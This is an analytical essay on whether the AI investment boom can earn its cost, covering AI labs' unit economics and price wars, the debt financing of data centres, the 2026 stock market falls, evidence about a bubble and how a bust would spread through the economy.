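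Adding this to the labs' revenue would count some of the money twice. In 2025, roughly $16 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI's and Microsoft's revenues from this business therefore add up to about $29 billion, but OpenAI's customers paid only $13 billion. Part of what Microsoft received must have come from OpenAI's investors.

The same dependence affects the hyperscalers' order backlogs, the contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's backlog stood at $625 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, according to Microsoft's quarterly results. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. These orders are worth little if the labs can't pay, even though a large backlog is usually a good sign. Amazon and Google would also lose as shareholders, since each owns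 a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Capital expenditure (capex) is already using up much of the hyperscalers' cash. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Its forecast capex for 2026 is $89 billion higher than in 2025, so its free cash flow will turn negative unless its operations generate about $78 billion more cash. Alphabet had more free cash flow in 2025, at $73.3 billion, but its capex is rising by more than $100 billion.

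### Profit on each sale, loss overall

Unit economics compares what a company earns from one unit of a product with what that unit costs to provide. For an AI lab, the unit is usually a million tokens. If a lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $3 on the computing to produce them, it makes $7. But it also has to train its next model, because customers will leave if a rival's model becomes much better.

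In this invented example, the price and the serving cost both halve in the second year, use triples, and the next model costs twice as much to train:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Cost of serving them | $3 | $1.50 |
| **Revenue** | **$10 billion** | **$15 billion** |
| Serving customers | $3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Training the next model | $6 billion | $12 billion |
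| Staff, sales and other costs | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| **Loss** | **$2 billion** | **$5.5 billion** |

The lab keeps 70% of every sale in both years, but its loss nearly triples. Selling more would help unless each increase in revenue leads the lab to train an even more expensive model.

The lab looks healthier if training is treated as an investment. It spent $6 billion in year 1 to train a model that brings in $15 billion in year 2. After serving costs, staff and sales, $6.5 billion is left, a return of about 8%. On this view, the lab loses money only because it is investing more each year. But if a rival releases a better model after nine months and takes the remaining sales, the first model never recovers its training cost.

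Anthropic's accounts follow the same pattern. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, it spent about $15 on serving customers, $60 on research and development, and $30 on everything else. (Kahn describes the $60 as spending on computing and infrastructure, but Anthropic's total computing costs were too low for that, so it probably includes researchers' pay.) The company could have made a large profit by stopping research, but only until its models fell behind.

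### Are AI companies selling below cost?

Zitron has long argued that AI companies sell their services for less than it costs to provide them. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo responds by citing Anthropic's accounts, which show that the company keeps about 85% of its revenue after serving costs. This is strong evidence that Anthropic does not lose money on a typical sale, but it does not answer the broader claim that labs lose money after paying for research. That is still true of OpenAI and was true of Anthropic in the third quarter.

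Subsidies are most likely in subscriptions, because heavy users pay the same as light ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much use a $200 monthly plan allows, valued at the per-token prices businesses pay. Anthropic's plan offered about five times as much as OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (2026), and both companies were cutting back what they offered.

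But list prices are far above the cost of serving a customer. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a subscriber on a $200 plan would have to use about $1,300 worth of tokens a month, at list prices, before Anthropic lost money serving them. Some subscribers surely do, but businesses that pay by use supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so subsidised subscriptions can't explain most of its growth.

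Jim Covello, the head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued in the same 2024 publication as Acemoglu's interview that AI was too expensive for the simple work it could do. His team had found that AI updated data in their company models faster than people did, but at six times the cost. He doubted that the cost would fall far enough, partly because Nvidia faced so little competition in chips.

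This part of Covello's case has weakened. The price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). At that rate, if AI cost six times as much as a person to do a task in 2024, it would have cost less than the person within a year. Agents offset some of the saving because they use many more tokens per job. Covello's other doubt, that customers would gain too little to justify the spending, is harder to dismiss.

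### Will competition remove the profits?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares AI labs to airlines. Airlines are very useful, but they have high fixed costs and sell near-identical seats, so they compete on price. The industry has rarely earned its cost of capital.

Prices are already falling. Within about ten days in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all released cheaper models or cut prices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's Sol model cost half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and that he would happily charge a quarter as much. 研外之意 argues that this would not hurt Anthropic much because its business customers care more about reliability and security than about price.

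The evidence since then is mixed. In May, hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a maker of personnel software, used Anthropic's models for 57% of their AI coding work and OpenAI's for 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By October OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI had also offered discounts to Replit, DataCamp and an American bank, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (2026). So at least some large customers do switch for a lower price.

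Across the whole company, though, the price war has cost Anthropic little so far. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

Anthropic's high margin makes the airline comparison more worrying in one respect. An airline that halves its fares soon fails to cover fuel and crew, which limits how far a price war can go. A lab that spends $15 to serve $100 of sales can cut its prices by 80% and still cover its serving costs. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same usage in the first half of 2026, its operating loss would have been $8.8 billion instead of $0.7 billion. Without lower serving costs, it would have needed about 2.4 times as much usage to make up the difference.

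Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best one was about three months behind the best closed models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that such models limit what labs can charge even if few customers adopt them. A business can threaten to switch to an open model when it negotiates, much as a railway passenger in 1850 benefited from a second route without taking it.

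Nicolas accepts that any given model will become a cheap commodity but thinks the labs can still prosper by staying ahead. He notes that very profitable companies depend on email and the web, which run on freely available standards. That example supports investing in AI products more than investing in AI models, since the inventors of email's standards did not collect those profits. But Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth in a year is good evidence that customers will pay a lot for a better model, even when a free one is only months behind.

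But staying ahead is expensive. A lab with a three-month lead has about three months to sell a model before a free alternative matches it. Customers don't all switch at once, because they have to test the new model and adapt their software. If they switch faster, labs will have less time to recover each model's training cost.

Falling costs do not guarantee that AI companies will earn enough to justify the investment either. If every lab's costs fall, competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to users. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Its sales therefore grew much faster than its computing costs, even as prices fell.

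### Do 95% of company AI projects earn nothing?

Sceptics often cite *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a research group that began at MIT. The report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

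The figure refers to tools that do a specific task, such as processing invoices. Its definition of success is demanding, since users or executives had to say that a tool had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

| | Tools for a specific task | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Tried in a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully introduced | 5% | 40% |

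The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never tried such a tool. Of those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which is not obviously bad for a new technology. The success rate among all organisations was eight times as high for general chatbots as the 5% for these tools, although many of the chatbots brought convenience more than profit.

The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, that is about three organisations. The results are based on what people said rather than on company accounts. A project with no marked effect after a few months may still have earned something. NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends agents as a solution to the problem it describes.

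The report is weak evidence that AI projects are worthless, and it is older than most of the tools businesses use in late 2026. The survey described earlier, in which 89% of executives had seen no effect on productivity, is much better evidence for the sceptics' view because it was much larger and did not depend on whether a particular project had succeeded.

### Is demand growing fast enough?

Anthropic's customers are behaving as if they see a benefit. In September 2026, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with 950 a year earlier. Customers it already had a year before were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Businesses don't usually multiply their spending so quickly without any sign of a benefit, though they do sometimes spend money on fashionable technology that doesn't help them.

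This growth is compatible with the executives' answers because much of it comes from programming, where AI is most useful and which employs a small share of workers. A few thousand companies can spend billions of dollars on coding tools while most executives notice nothing. Whether demand will spread beyond programmers is a harder question for investors, because programming alone is unlikely to support spending of several trillion dollars.

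In October 2026 customers still wanted more AI computing than companies could supply. Anthropic bought expensive short-term computing, which it would hardly have done if cheaper capacity had been available. But a shortage of chips is weaker evidence of a good return than it looks, because part of the demand comes from labs spending investors' money and shortages can end quickly. By early December The Information was reporting unsold servers with Nvidia chips and falling rental rates.

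Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year. If that doubled every year, it would reach $570 billion a year around the start of 2029. By then, the chips that hyperscalers bought in 2025 would be more than halfway through a five-year life, and the hyperscalers would have bought many more. Counting other AI sellers' revenue would bring the date forward. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies faster growth than this, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth will slow.

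The labs are therefore close enough to the required path that financial failure is not certain. They have grown much faster than the sceptics expected, but they have to repeat that growth from a far higher base while prices fall.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Futurism reported at the time that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

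Character.AI's investors face a severe loss, but the case is weak evidence about AI investment as a whole. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service, which have little to do with the cost of computing or the demand for coding tools. The service is due to keep running under its new owner, and customers who leave can use another company's chatbot, so most of the demand for computing may survive. Character.AI was also tiny by the standards of the build-out. OpenAI expects to burn $32 million about every six hours in 2026. If OpenAI itself failed, the effects would be much larger, because cloud companies are building data centres to fill its orders.

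## How is the build-out financed, and what if returns disappoint?

Hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI build-out mostly from the profits of their older businesses. Spending has since outgrown those profits, so hyperscalers and their data-center landlords are borrowing more, often through separate companies whose debts do not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. If returns disappoint, lenders as well as shareholders could lose money.

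### From cash to debt

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to have much less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), explains why such companies now borrow instead of selling new shares: share prices are volatile, new shares dilute existing owners' stakes, and a loan spreads the cost of a building over its long life. Selling shares is still possible, and Anthropic raised $81 billion that way in November 2026.

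Private credit is a fast-growing source of loans. Investment funds lend directly to companies, without going through a bank or the bond market. By early 2026 these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all their loans. Aldasoro and colleagues expect that amount to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They define AI-related companies broadly, including cloud computing and "big data" companies.

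Morgan Stanley expects private credit to contribute much more. In a forecast cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, the bank estimates that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that outside investors will provide more than half of it. About $1.15 trillion of the total would be debt, including $800 billion from private credit.

The debt is concentrated in buildings and power connections. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money, while developers borrow 70% to 80% of the cost of the data centres that house them. Hyperscalers commit to renting these data centres. According to the rating agency Moody's, they have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

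Private credit funds charge AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge others. Aldasoro and colleagues think this conflicts with the high share prices of AI companies, so either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future profits. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. A lender earns only the agreed interest however well a company does, so a company can be an average credit risk and still have a chance of enormous profits. Also, many of the borrowers are not the companies whose shares have soared.

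### One data centre, from tenant to lender

Meta's Hyperion project, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes in detail, is a data centre with about two gigawatts of capacity. Its financing works as follows:

1. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint company, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025, about 90% of the project's $30 billion cost. Beignet is part of a network of special-purpose vehicles, companies set up for a single project so that its debts stay separate from its owners' debts.
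3. Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. Its rent will pay the bondholders.
4. Meta can leave at the end of any lease. Beignet would then sell the site, and if the price were below a guaranteed minimum, Meta would pay the difference.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs, a site this size needs about $26 billion for buildings and power and another $56 billion for chips and other equipment. The $30 billion therefore seems to cover mainly the long-lived part of the project, which makes the bonds safer.

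Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the higher rate adds more than $5 billion in interest, which Meta covers through higher rent. In return, Meta looks less indebted, because neither the future rent nor the guarantee counts as a liability on its balance sheet, even though Meta is certain to owe one or the other.

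Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when Beignet owes $25 billion and the guaranteed minimum is also $25 billion, but the site sells for only $15 billion. (These figures are invented.)

| | Meta honours the guarantee | Meta cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the site | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Payment from Meta | $10 billion | $0 |
| Bondholders receive | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Beignet's owners receive | $0 | $0 |

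In the first case, Meta and Beignet's owners take the whole loss. In the second, the bondholders lose 40% of what they are owed. They would also lose money if Meta stopped paying rent during a lease, because their protection depends on Meta's finances. The bonds' credit rating is one notch below Meta's, which suggests that investors are relying mainly on Meta.

AI labs are weaker tenants than hyperscalers. OpenAI has no public credit rating, so it gets most of its computing through hyperscalers, which can borrow or sign long leases more easily. If OpenAI stopped paying, the hyperscaler would still owe rent to its landlord. The hyperscaler's shareholders would lose first, and the landlord's lenders would lose only if the hyperscaler could not pay either.

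### When a chipmaker funds its customer

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to build ten gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) wrote that the lines between revenue and equity were blurring in such deals.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion, because it got its $10 billion back and in effect paid for the shares with the chips. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia has to write off the $10 billion, leaving it with a $3 billion loss on the deal.

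Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. Carmakers, for example, lend money to car buyers. This is ordinary supplier finance if customers can repay it from their own income and would have bought about as much without it. If they couldn't have bought without it, the supplier's sales overstate demand, because those sales depend on what the supplier is willing to fund rather than on what users will pay for.

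OpenAI is somewhere in between. Customers pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, so demand for its products is real, but it burns even more cash than that, so much of its computing depends on investors, of whom Nvidia is only one. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, ten gigawatts of data centres need about $280 billion of equipment, so even Nvidia's full $100 billion would pay for just over a third of it. But some of OpenAI's other investors also sell to it. Microsoft, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing to it.

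The hedge-fund manager Doug Kass, quoted in *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, said the industry was "buying its own revenue in circular fashion". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said critics of its deal with OpenAI were "thinking too small". The deal gave OpenAI the chance to become one of AMD's largest shareholders, which works more like a discount paid in shares than an investment in a customer. Su has an interest in selling chips, but a discount is less likely than an investment to create sales that don't reflect demand from users.

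The greater danger in these deals is that losses happen at the same time. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Nvidia would lose part of its sales and its OpenAI shares would lose value.

### The market falls of 2026

AI shares fell sharply in three places during 2026:

| Period | Share index | Fall | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June to July | KOSPI (South Korea) | 44% in 40 days | Slow returns on AI data centres, and weaker demand for memory chips |
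| July to October | STAR 50 (China) | 40% | Limits on exports, and weak demand |
| 6 October to 20 November | S&P 500 (United States) | More than 10% | Heavy AI spending, and political opposition to data centres |

South Korea's index fell so far partly because two memory chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, made up more than half of it.

American stocks fell most on 20 November, when the S&P 500 dropped 3.7% to 6,910, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). That put the index in a correction, meaning a fall of more than 10% from its record. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3%, and Nvidia fell 13.8%. Anthropic, on its second day of trading, fell 9.1% to $88.30, still above its $83 offering price.

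Some of the causes had little to do with AI's profitability. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct. Candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction had also won seats in the midterm elections. Most shares outside technology rose that day.

The following week was the American market's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Prices fell again on 4 December, when the S&P 500 lost 1.5% to close at 7,297 and the Nasdaq lost 2.4% to close at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Both indexes were still 5% to 7% above their 20 November levels, but the S&P 500 was at least 5% below its October record. Nvidia fell another 7.8%, partly because it was expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts. CoreWeave, which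 rents out AI chips, was down 12% an hour before the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### What do falling prices show about returns?

A share price depends on both the profits investors expect and the return they require, so it can fall even if nobody expects lower profits. If payments to shareholders grow by 4% a year, for example, raising the required return from 8% to 9% cuts the price by a fifth. Rising interest rates can raise the required return, but they do not explain the drop in share prices on 20 November, because yields on American government bonds fell that day. Investors must have expected lower profits or wanted a higher return for taking risks.

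Predictions of weak AI demand or a market crash could be wrong. Korean investors sold in July partly because they feared weaker demand for memory chips, but by October customers wanted more AI computing than companies could supply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, quotes an executive at the broker E*Trade who said that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets, which are falls of at least 20%.

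Falling prices can still affect the build-out by making money harder to raise. In November SpaceX had to offer 8.3% interest to sell $32 billion of debt, and one analyst saw this as a sign that weaker AI borrowers were losing access to credit. Hyperscalers can draw on profits from their other businesses, but companies such as CoreWeave have much less to draw on.

The 4 December news about OpenAI's revenue is better evidence about returns than the share prices are. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Its revenue has to grow quickly in every quarter to meet its forecast for 2027. Two flat months do not prove that it can't, and some of its customers may have moved to rivals, which would leave the industry's total revenue unchanged. But if Anthropic's sales also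 stopped growing, the build-out would be far from earning its cost of capital.

### Is it a bubble?

Many people in the AI industry think at least part of the investment boom is a bubble. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that "there's obviously a bubble in the private market", according to Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*. He was referring to start-ups valued at tens of billions of dollars with almost nothing to show. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai had also acknowledged a bubble. These admissions are somewhat more credible because all three benefit from enthusiasm about AI.

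*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study that found 37 of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries led to bubbles. The investment firm GMO (2026) argues that great technologies tend to go through a bubble and a bust before they mature. This history is a good reason to expect a bubble at some point, but it doesn't show that prices are too high now.

In late 2025 the price of American shares passed 40 times their average profits over the previous ten years, for the first time since the dot-com boom. The Economist found that high values of this ratio tend to precede poor returns over the next ten years, but it found no correlation with returns over the next year, so the ratio does not help predict a crash.

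Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs has argued that the large AI companies' share prices have risen because their profits have, and that the shares are cheaper relative to expected profits than in the dot-com boom. This argument is strong for Microsoft or Google, whose older businesses are very profitable, but weaker for chipmakers, whose profits come from the build-out itself. If hyperscalers stopped buying chips, Nvidia's profits would collapse, and its shares would turn out to have been overpriced even if they had looked cheap relative to this year's profits.

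Researchers at London Business School and the University of Cambridge produced the most widely reported estimate, a 97% probability of an AI bubble (Grotteria and Othen, 2026, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*). According to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), they trained language models to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets from 170 years of The Economist for signs of speculation, such as excited stories about easy profits. They then used three statistical methods to convert the scores into probabilities for September 2026. The same approach gave 94% for the period before the dot-com crash.

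The 97% is the highest of the three results. The other two methods gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). None of the three is the probability of a crash. The study found that journalists warn of crashes far too often. On average, their articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time.

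That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 5.7% is an average over all periods, most of them calm. The study found that crashes followed when its index rose above 40% to 50%. Two of the three methods put AI near that threshold, and one puts it far above it. But the threshold rests on few cases, since there were only a handful of big bubbles in 170 years. The study is fair evidence that people are writing about AI as they did about earlier bubbles, but much weaker evidence that a crash is close.

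### How would a bust spread?

Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* distinguishes a bust that affects only shares from a more dangerous one that also involves debt. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that policymakers have little to fear from large losses as long as shareholders bear them, and should worry mainly if AI investment relies on bank credit or encourages risk-taking elsewhere. By that standard, the shift to debt financing has made a bust more dangerous than it would have been in 2024.

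The table gives rough estimates for a severe bust in the United States, in which AI investment halves, share prices fall about as badly as in the dot-com crash, and lenders lose 30% of what they have lent.

| Channel | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less investment | Half of 1% of GDP, of which 60% was imported | GDP falls by 0.2% |
| Poorer households | A loss of $16 trillion, with spending cut by 3 cents per dollar lost | Spending falls by $480 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP |
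| Bad loans | 30% of the $1.15 trillion of debt that Morgan Stanley expects by 2028 | Lenders lose $345 billion |

The first effect is small because much of the equipment comes from abroad. In other estimates, the economy appears far more dependent on AI. Oliver Wyman cites an estimate by Jason Furman that AI infrastructure accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, while Aldasoro and colleagues attribute almost half of growth in recent quarters to information technology as a whole. Such figures can overstate the effect of a bust, because cutting investment also cuts imports. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would suffer more.

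The effect on household spending could be much larger. The dot-com crash destroyed an estimated $5 trillion of wealth, about half of a year's GDP at the time. A loss of the same share of GDP today would be $16 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, which implies a fall of about $480 billion. That estimate is probably high, since foreigners would bear some of the loss and households would adjust their spending over several years. There are already small signs of this effect. In November, the Americans with the largest shareholdings reported that their finances had got worse, according to Lichtenberg, even as consumer confidence rose overall.

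Credit losses are the hardest to judge. The average private credit fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI-related companies, so losing half the value of those loans would cost it about 2.5% of its portfolio. But funds that specialise in data centres could fail. Lenders also cut back on other loans after heavy losses, which could hurt companies unrelated to AI. Nobody can say how large this effect would be while so much of the debt is off balance sheets. Aldasoro and colleagues called the overall risk moderate in January, but by October nearly all of the Federal Reserve's policymakers were concerned about AI debt.

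Aldasoro and colleagues examined six past booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and the dot-com boom, and found that GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. The AI boom was about half that size in their data, but the data stop in 2025, and hyperscalers have since raised their capex sharply.

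Central banks normally cut interest rates in a downturn. That would be harder now, because American inflation is high and investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates on 9 December. A deep enough downturn would lower inflation and make cuts easier, but probably only after much of the damage was done.

### What would still be useful?

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt data centre at $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, power connections for $0.4 billion, and chips and other equipment for $5.6 billion. If construction stopped, most of the equipment would be obsolete within about five years, leaving about a third of the original investment.

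Even that third could lose value. A rack of ordinary servers used to need 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can need 120 or more and often needs liquid cooling. Future chips could likewise require expensive changes to today's buildings. Power connections are probably the safest part, since new ones take years to get and other industries could use them. But training a model does not require being near its users, so some sites are far from cities and would be harder to reuse.

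In the meantime, a crash could make AI cheaper. In the earlier worked example, the owner of $1 trillion of new data centres needed about $250 billion of revenue a year. Someone who bought the same data centres for 30% of their cost, while they were still new, would need only about $106 billion and could charge much less. If the chips were already two or three years old, the buyer would get fewer years of use from them.

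If funding stopped, the development of new models would slow more than the use of existing ones. Anthropic spends only a small part of its revenue on serving customers, so it, or whoever took over its models, could keep selling them. Research costs much more and would shrink. OpenAI in particular would have to cut its spending drastically.

How much a funding stop would delay productivity gains depends on the source of those gains. Low forecasts such as Acemoglu's assume little progress beyond the models of 2023, so a stop would barely delay the gains they predict unless a recession also kept businesses from reorganising. It would delay the gains in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario much more, because those require both better models and much more capital.

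The dot-com crash suggests that productivity can keep growing after investors have lost their money. American productivity grew quickly until about 2005 as businesses learned to use the technology they had bought. After an AI crash, businesses would have less time to learn before their suppliers had to raise money for new chips.
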